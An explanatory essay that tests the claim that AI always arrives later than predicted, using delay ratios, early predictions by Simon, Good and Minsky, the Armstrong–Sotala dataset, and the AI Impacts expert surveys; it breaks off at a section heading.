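# Expert forecasts of AI timelines and the claim that AI always takes longer than predicted

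## What "it always takes longer" claims, and how to test it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Many come from asking experts. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to judge how soon they need to prepare. Readers often push the dates back, reasoning that AI has always taken longer than experts predicted.

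Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in an April 2026 lecture that human-level intelligence is almost certainly harder to build than people think. His reason was that over 70 years of AI, "it's always been much harder than we thought" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He may be right, but his argument rests on the errors of past forecasts, which anyone can check against what happened.

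### How forecasters arrive at a date

A timeline starts from a milestone, a stated achievement such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or the automation of a job. Organisers of surveys and forecasting websites ask either for the date when the milestone will happen or for the probability that it will happen by a given date. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, shows both kinds of answer from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. When the organisers choose respondents for their knowledge of a field, the exercise is called expert elicitation.

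The usual summary of a forecast is its median date, the year by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article on one expert survey, points out that a 50% date is about as likely to be too early as too late. So a single milestone that arrives after its median date is weak evidence that AI takes longer than predicted, though a long run of them would be strong evidence.

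Forecasts of human-level AI can be hard to compare. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person may "predict" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it becomes almost certain. They may also have different events in mind. When the researcher Pei Wang was asked about human-level AI, he took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. When Nils Nilsson was asked a similar question, he replaced it with one about machines doing around 80% of human jobs.

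Superforecasters are identified by their excellent records in past forecasting tournaments, not by their knowledge of AI, and are usually generalists. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI risk, reports that superforecasters put 2.3% on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, so their score on that question is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. If AI had failed, it would have been about 0.0005.

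AI researchers know the subject but have no particular training in forecasting, while superforecasters are trained in forecasting but have no particular knowledge of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds no empirical basis for ranking one kind of skill above the other.

A forecaster can also set aside the details of the case and predict from how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. This is called an outside view. The similar cases are the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the base rate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes an outside view of AI's effect on the economy in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). His reference class runs from domesticated animals to container shipping, and he says every member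 needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. He therefore expects AI to take decades too.

### The argument in full

"It always takes longer" is an outside view too. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dates that people predicted for AI milestones have usually passed with the milestone unmet.
2. Ambitious projects usually run late.
3. Today's AI forecasts belong in a reference class with those predictions and projects.
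4. So forecasters should move today's dates back.

The claims about old predictions and late projects are matters of record. Psychologists call people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take the "planning fallacy". Whether today's forecasts belong with these cases is much more open to dispute. When a reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might be shortening the old cycles, he answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his earlier examples had made. That is a fair warning to someone who offers only hope, but anyone who applied it as a general rule could never recognise an exception. Measurements of adoption and capability could answer the reader's question.

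Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion contains no number. The best-known statement of the heuristic, Hofstadter's law, is a good joke about planning but has the same gap. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "It always takes longer than you expect, even when you take into account Hofstadter's ..." His example was computer chess. People had once predicted that a machine would become world champion within ten years, and ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away. Read literally, the law can't produce a date, because every correction requires another. Someone who moves a forecast from 2035 to 2045 now expects 2045, and so must move it again.

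AI later progressed faster than Hofstadter himself had expected. In Amy Jo Kim's 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, he recalled thinking that it would take "hundreds of years" to get anything even remotely like a human mind. He said the speed of recent progress had caught him completely off guard, and he now wavered between five years, 20 years and having no idea.

The conclusion also assumes that forecasters have not already allowed for delay. An expert who remembers the old failures may have added ten years before answering the survey, and a reader who adds another ten counts the same failures twice. Scott Alexander describes this trap on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2022). Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing dramatic will happen consults several experts, hears them all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure, although the experts were only applying the same rule of thumb. However,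 a forecaster can allow for delay and still allow too little, as Brooks's 2018 forecasts for robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight show. Many readers thought them very pessimistic, yet Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges them a little too optimistic overall. This evidence is limited, because Brooks scored his own forecasts and many of them concern getting hardware into use.

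### Late, slow and gradual

Three claims about AI are independent, though people often conflate them: that it always takes longer than predicted, that it advances in small steps, and that it advances slowly.

Small steps can add up quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which is extremely fast by historical standards but doesn't require any single jump. Sarma and colleagues also note that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with some of the earliest predicted dates, may be compatible with gradual change.

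A technology can take a long time to arrive and still be early, because whether it is late depends on what was forecast. If a forecaster in 2000 predicted a milestone for 2060 and it arrived in 2050, it took half a century but came ten years early. Brooks's evidence that technologies take decades to spread is therefore a reason to postpone forecasts that assumed a few years, but not those that already assumed decades.

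### Why people expect delay

The technology failures people remember are real, but they are a poor sample of forecasts. Brooks mentions expert systems, which were supposed to capture specialists' knowledge so that companies could lay them off, along with IBM's Watson, the blockchain and the metaverse. AI Impacts suspects that people are more likely to record a prediction if it says AI will arrive soon, and that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts. It roughly guesses that voluntary public statements give earlier dates than surveys do, by less than a decade, and that groups selected for optimism give dates around two decades earlier than other people. If that is right, a correction based on the famous failures would be too large for a survey, although a survey of AI researchers would still be biased by the optimism of people who enter the field.

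Financial interest may also explain some early forecasts. The technology news site OODA Loop reports that LeCun dismissed a forecast by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in less than five years. LeCun said Huang gains from such talk because "he's supplying the weapons" in the AI war. The suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to sceptics with something to sell. LeCun's own company has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models, which he calls a dead end. A financial interest is a reason to give a person's forecast less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. If interest explains the early dates, forecasters with nothing to sell should give later and more accurate ones, which can be tested.

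Caution is also safer for a forecaster's reputation. Alexander tells a parable about a volcano with a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting in any year. An adviser who always says it is not erupting has a 96% chance of getting through a forty-year career without a mistake (0.999 to the fortieth power), and the queen promotes him over colleagues who study the lava and sometimes raise false alarms. Alexander also thinks it is more humiliating to miss what a simple rule would have caught than to miss something that nobody else foresaw. Brier scores do not fix this problem. Someone who gives 0% to each of a thousand predicted upheavals, one of which happens, gets an almost perfect score of 0.001, even though the forecasts were useless to anyone who needed warning of the one that happened.

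Finally, "not this year" is usually a correct forecast because most years look much like the year before. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, on May 11, 1997, according to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*. A person who said "not this year" every year from 1958 was right 39 times and then wrong once. That person would have had nearly as good a record if the machine had won in 1968, as Simon and Newell predicted. "Not this year" and "later than the experts say" are therefore different claims, and success with one is not evidence for the other.

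All four considerations explain why a person might expect delay, whether or not delay is coming. To test that expectation, we have to compare predicted dates with actual ones.

### The delay ratio

The delay ratio is the time a milestone actually took divided by the time forecast, with both counted from the year of the forecast:

delay ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) ÷ (year forecast − year of forecast)

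Above 1 the milestone came late, and below 1 it came early. For chess, Simon and Newell allowed 10 years and the machine took 39, so the ratio is 3.9. (Deep Blue won a match against the champion and never held the title, so a strict judge might call the prediction still unmet.)

One milestone in a 2016 survey of AI researchers arrived early. The researchers' median forecast for a system that could explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game was 2026, but Asterisk dates the achievement to 2022. That is 6 years instead of the predicted 10, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.6.

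The choice of ratio can move a forecast by decades. If a forecast made in 2026 gives a date of 2036, multiplying its ten-year horizon by 3.9 moves the date to 2065, while multiplying it by 0.6 moves the date to 2032.

An ordinary average of the ratios can overstate how late milestones run, because early arrivals all fall between 0 and 1 while late ones have no upper limit. If one milestone takes twice as long as forecast (2) and another takes half as long (0.5), the errors are equal and opposite, but the average is 1.25. The median of many ratios avoids most of this bias, and so does the geometric mean, which is exactly 1 for this pair. The ratio also exaggerates small delays on short forecasts. A three-year delay gives a ratio of 4 on a one-year forecast and 1.1 on a thirty-year one.

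### Forecasts that are still open

Many milestones have not happened, so their delay ratios are only partly known. Statisticians call this censoring, and it distorts old and new records in opposite directions.

Simon also predicted, in 1965, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 2026 that forecast has a delay ratio of at least 3, and the ratio grows every year. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which closed its forecasts in October 2022, gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In 2026 we know only that their ratio exceeds about 0.11. Their date will have been too late if advanced AI arrives in the next few years, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2060.

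A collection of old predictions about human-level AI will make forecasters look too optimistic because the milestone has not arrived. The collection can include dates that proved too early but none that proved too late, however many people were too cautious. Scoring recent forecasts before their dates have passed creates the opposite bias. If forecasters in 2020 had dated a hundred milestones to 2030 with perfect judgment, fifty would come early and fifty late. By 2026, perhaps thirty would have happened, all of them early. The other seventy could not be scored yet, so a careless scorer would conclude that forecasters expect too little progress.

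The safest remedy is to score only forecasts whose dates have passed, and to count a milestone as late if it still hasn't happened. Asterisk's tally nearly follows this rule, but it counts the game-explaining system as an early success even though its forecast date, 2026, was still to come when the article appeared. The tally leaves out another milestone due in 2026, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, which had not happened. Milestones due in 2026 could therefore add to the early count but not to the late one. Strict scoring removes this bias, but the only recent forecasts it leaves are short-range.

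The wording of a forecast can have the same effect as censoring. Brooks states many of his predictions as "no earlier than" dates, which can be proved wrong only if the event happens earlier. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he writes that he now considers his dates for people living on Mars wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years arrive.

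The milestone people care about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. Sarma and colleagues observe that no forecast of AGI has yet come true, so nobody has a track record of dating it correctly. Every delay ratio for a completed milestone comes from a narrower achievement, and whether it applies to AGI again depends on the choice of reference class.

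## Public predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

The premise that AI has usually missed its predicted dates rests mostly on forecasts made by a few founders of the field between 1957 and 1970. Those forecasts were much too early, and the surviving evidence suggests they were also bolder than what most computer scientists expected at the time.

### The founders' dates

Herbert Simon announced the best-known of these forecasts at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He wrote the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions. Besides a computer chess champion, they expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, and to write music that critics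 considered to have real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

The delay ratio for chess is 4.0 if counted from the talk and 3.9 if counted from its publication. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, scored all the predictions for an internet mailing list a few months after Deep Blue's win. His nearest match for the theorem prediction was from 1996, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. That gives a ratio of 3.9, which is generous because a person had posed the problem and the program only found the proof. Sullivan offered no match for the music prediction and thought the psychology prediction was hard to assess.

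In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is defensible if the aim was to predict what computers would eventually do, but not as a judgment of the predicted dates.

Simon's most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", is often dated to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which raises the lower bound on its delay ratio from 3.0 to 3.3. The prediction about "any work" was wrong, but the full forecast was less sweeping. Simon went on to argue that people would keep their economic advantage in work on rough terrain, in some kinds of unstructured problem solving and in face-to-face services.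 Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that Simon's predictions about how people and machines would divide the work have held up remarkably well.

The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (between 1972 and 1989), provided that it came within a century at all. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and science would be advancing explosively. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved his central date 16 years later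 in the eight years since 1962, which partly corrected for delay, but the new estimate was still too early.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 30 years, he was predicting that this would happen by 1997.

A much shorter forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw the article, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. The article misspells the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although the robot could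 barely get down a straight corridor.

The table gives each forecast's delay ratio. Human-level AI is still outstanding in 2026, so most of the figures are lower bounds.

| Forecast | Date given | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | 4.0 (met in 1997) |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 3.9 or more (1996 on a generous reading) |
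| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | 1979 | at least 3.3 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 1980 | at least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines | 1978 | at least 4.0 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 at the latest | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect left | about 1997 | about 2 or more |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | at least 2.3 |
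| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | 1978 at the latest | at least 7 |

The quotation that Minsky disowned has the worst ratio by a wide margin. Everything else in the table comes from four men.

### The quiet years after 1973

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had gone. Researchers who searched for published predictions found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men projected the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's.

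The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, such as the expert systems companies bought for jobs like configuring computer orders. Senior researchers were uneasy about the excitement, and at a 1984 panel they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues. Muehlhauser calls the evidence on this period mixed, and some magazine writers did talk of machines with genuine intelligence. Still, the claim that AI experts have promised human-level machines in every decade is probably wrong about the 1980s.

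### A collection of 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Where a forecaster had named a year with 50% likelihood, he used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a group of expert opinions with the median expert's date. Vague phrases required judgment. For example, a 1990 prediction that AI would come "within thirty years" gives a date of 2005 if the phrase describes a range and 2020 if it describes a deadline.

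The predicted dates vary widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts are common. But 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation for this cluster, that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career.

Forecasters can rationally move their predicted date back by a year every year if they think AI has the same chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened before. A forecaster who put that chance at 3.4% could give a median of twenty years in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without contradiction, because the chance of no arrival in twenty years is 0.966 to the twentieth power, or about 0.5. The length of the wait is evidence against the 3.4% figure, since at that rate AI had only about a 9% chance of still being absent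 69 years after Simon's talk. The record gave forecasters good reason to lower the yearly chance as time passed, but it is weaker evidence that they were picking a convenient number. AI Impacts also sees little sign that the bulge comes from a bias.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

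Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Research on expertise finds that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they get quick feedback, and when they can break the problem into parts. Nobody has built a human-level AI, so forecasters get no feedback. The only feature of the task that Armstrong and Sotala found clearly helpful is that people expect and tolerate some errors.

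Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People can predict grind fairly well if they aren't personally involved in the project, but insight is much harder to predict. As an example, they ask how anyone could estimate when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859. Forecasters who derive a date for AI from the growth of computing power treat the problem as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed.

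These are strong reasons to distrust a precise date, but not to expect a later one. A forecaster who can't tell when an insight will come may guess too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala therefore concluded that people should greatly widen the uncertainty around any predicted date.

### The spreadsheet error

The paper found that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 34% were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the 33 labelled "non-expert". If research experience made no difference to people's forecasts, there would be little point in asking researchers. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding two years later.

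Armstrong and Sotala misread a column of their dataset when they divided forecasters into experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached a date, in which 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority". That label seems to have meant that the forecaster was either an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on experts. Armstrong and Sotala therefore counted AI researchers who offered a model or an argument as non-experts, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, as an expert. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others appeared in both groups because the dataset held several predictions from each of them. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

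Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. "AGI" in the table stands for researchers who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers. This fits AI Impacts' suspicion that optimists are more likely to become experts.

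Much of the 2012 paper still holds. Its findings that forecasts disagree widely, that many cluster around twenty years ahead, and that the Maes-Garreau law fails don't depend on who counts as an expert. Its theoretical case for doubting expert judgment also stands, but without the result that seemed to confirm it.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the others and found that the two groups had similar time horizons. They suggested that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weak because 15 is a small sample and because human-level AI did not exist by 2012, so only failed predictions could have come due by then.

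### Who is missing from the record

A person who thought that human-level AI was a century away had little reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move towards it. He also examined the sources of the 65 forecasts by individuals in an edited version of the dataset. Only 5 came from the first generation of AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website created by the Singularity Institute, whose staff also compiled the dataset. Compilers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

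A poll from the early 1970s gives some idea of what the less outspoken majority of researchers thought. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. That is more than ten times the number of people who made the early forecasts in the dataset. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. About three quarters expected it to take longer than Simon or Good had predicted. Under Armstrong's rule for groups of experts, the dataset counts all 67 as one entry, with the same weight as one remark by Minsky.

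The median forecast in the poll was still too optimistic. The median respondent chose 50 years or less, which meant a date no later than 2022, so the delay ratio is already at least 1.08 and rising. This error is far smaller than the founders' threefold and fourfold errors, and the 42% of respondents who said more than 50 years have been right so far. However, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that the article gives almost no details of the poll's method, and Michie himself wrote that no objective basis for such forecasts existed.

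A 2006 poll also differed from public predictions. It asked the audience at a conference marking fifty years of AI for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Only 9 (7%) chose 25 years or less, although such dates are the most common among public predictions. "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, which explains some of the difference, but published predictions were still a poor guide to this audience's views.

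Some early sceptics put their doubts on record. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances from the programming methods of the day within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neural networks in that time. Muehlhauser guesses that with 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits this is easy to think in hindsight.

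Doubters also made confident mistakes, which collections of predicted dates don't include. A claim that AI is impossible has no date, so Armstrong and Sotala classed such claims as a different type of prediction, and none could be among the 95. Good recalled that when Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. He also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

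Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was right to doubt the ten-year date, but anyone who concluded from the difficulty of chess that a machine would never beat the champion was proved wrong by 1997.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most substantial of the early critics, and his record is better than that of the people he criticised. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, to be poor, but after reading it he decided that its objections to the AI methods of the 1960s were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient". He was careless in his wording, though, and often wrote that something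 was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser reads him, he meant a computer programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the time. The narrower claim was a good forecast about that method, but the claim as he wrote it would have ruled out the neural networks that now recognise images and translate languages, which run on digital computers.

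## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce the bias towards optimists in the public record because the organisers choose whom to ask, and a researcher who expects human-level AI in a century counts as much as one who expects it in a decade. Michie's 1973 poll was an early attempt. Larger surveys began about forty years later, and one team has since asked nearly the same questions in four different years. Comparing the answers shows whether researchers kept predicting later dates.

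### How the dates moved

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of people working in AI or the theory of AI. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group.

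AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

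AI Impacts also asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks separately about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, it tells respondents to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

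The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%, and how far away that year was at the time.

| Survey | HLMI date | Years remaining | FAOL date | Years remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (weaker definition) | 2040 to 2050 | about 27 to 37 | not asked | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
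| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The "years remaining" until HLMI fell from 45 in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas the number would have stayed constant if human-level AI were always the same number of years away. If researchers had kept their 2016 date, the number would have fallen by six by 2022. In the combined forecast it fell by seven, and then by another fourteen a year later. Müller and Bostrom asked about a much easier milestone and surveyed different people, so the rise between the first two rows doesn't show that researchers postponed their forecasts.

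The FAOL dates are less consistent. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved almost thirty years later, which fits the claim that AI always takes longer than predicted, but over the next year it moved 48 years earlier.

In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a similar group's 50% date for "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) was 2060. HLMI means that machines collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. Among participants who had also answered in 2016, the combined HLMI date had moved from 2062 to 2076. There were few of these repeat participants and the shift could easily be chance, but researchers were not moving steadily towards earlier dates before 2022.

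The large change came in the autumn of 2023, the year ChatGPT first came into wide public use and OpenAI released GPT-4. Respondents may have learned something about the pace of progress, or been caught up in the excitement. The increase in venues surveyed, from two in 2022 to six, probably does not explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to opinion.

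Forecasts for narrower achievements moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier, about a third of the time that had remained in the 2022 forecast. Researchers have much less direct evidence for dating HLMI than for dating a task like folding laundry, so the larger shift is unsurprising.

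These revisions are a weak test of the heuristic that AI always takes longer than predicted. If the heuristic is right, researchers will keep finding that they were too optimistic and move their forecasts later. A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in this way, because a forecaster who expects to give a later date next year already has a reason to give it now. In the AI Impacts surveys, the HLMI date moved earlier in 2022 and again in 2023. Two revisions are too few to support a rule that forecasts will keep moving earlier, and they don't show whether 2047 is right.

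Nor does the absence of HLMI in 2026 count against the 2023 respondents. Their combined forecast gave it only a 10% chance by 2027.

### Tasks and occupations

The two AI Impacts questions seem to describe nearly the same event, yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and call it surprising.

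They don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some people who answered the FAOL question may have allowed for a war or another disaster. Before the FAOL question, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may be more cautious about "all occupations" than someone asked about tasks in the abstract. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

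Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace people. Sarma and colleagues say the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excludes deployment. If specialists in AI forecasting read the question that way, some of the respondents probably did too.

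The forecasts for individual tasks contain a similar oddity. In 2023 the combined forecast for solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, or about 2050, three years after the date for machines that do every task better than people. It would be strange to expect the first such proof to come years after machines surpass people at everything, including mathematical research. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, though, since a machine could be better than all mathematicians and still fail to solve a particular problem.

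Different people answered the different questions, so no individual necessarily held all of these views. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question, 774 answered the FAOL question, and about 250 answered the question on each task. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. Most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts therefore comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

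A reader who wants to add a few years for delay has to choose between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Multiplying the 24 years remaining until HLMI by 1.5 gives 2059, which is still 57 years before the unadjusted FAOL date. If respondents gave later dates for FAOL because they were already accounting for obstacles and slow adoption, a further correction would count the same delays twice.

### Asking for a year or a probability

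AI Impacts also randomised the framing of every question about dates. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts calls these the "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years" framings.

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years. But in 2023 the wording doubled the estimated time to a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years in the group who named years to 34 years in the group who named probabilities.

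Answers to the 2016 survey also depended on how the question was asked. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 40, but when they were asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. The gap was similar for an AI that could write a top-forty hit, with a median of 10 years for a 50% chance in one version and a 27.5% chance within 10 years in the other.

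The effect is not universal. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the two versions for ten of the narrower tasks. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five of them, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. The choice of version seems to matter most for distant and unfamiliar milestones, although ten tasks are too few to be sure.

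Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The published figure of 24 years for HLMI is a compromise between 17 and 34, and doesn't reflect the typical answer to either one.

In the 2023 survey, the wording of the question has a larger effect on the forecast than multiplying the time remaining by 1.5 to correct for delays. The first group's answers gave a date of 2040, and the second group's gave 2057. The correction would move the first date to about 2049, which is still eight years earlier than the uncorrected second date.

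Changes over time can still be informative because AI Impacts kept both versions in every survey. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure from 2022. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore too large for wording to explain, although the dates remain uncertain by decades.

### From answers to a single date

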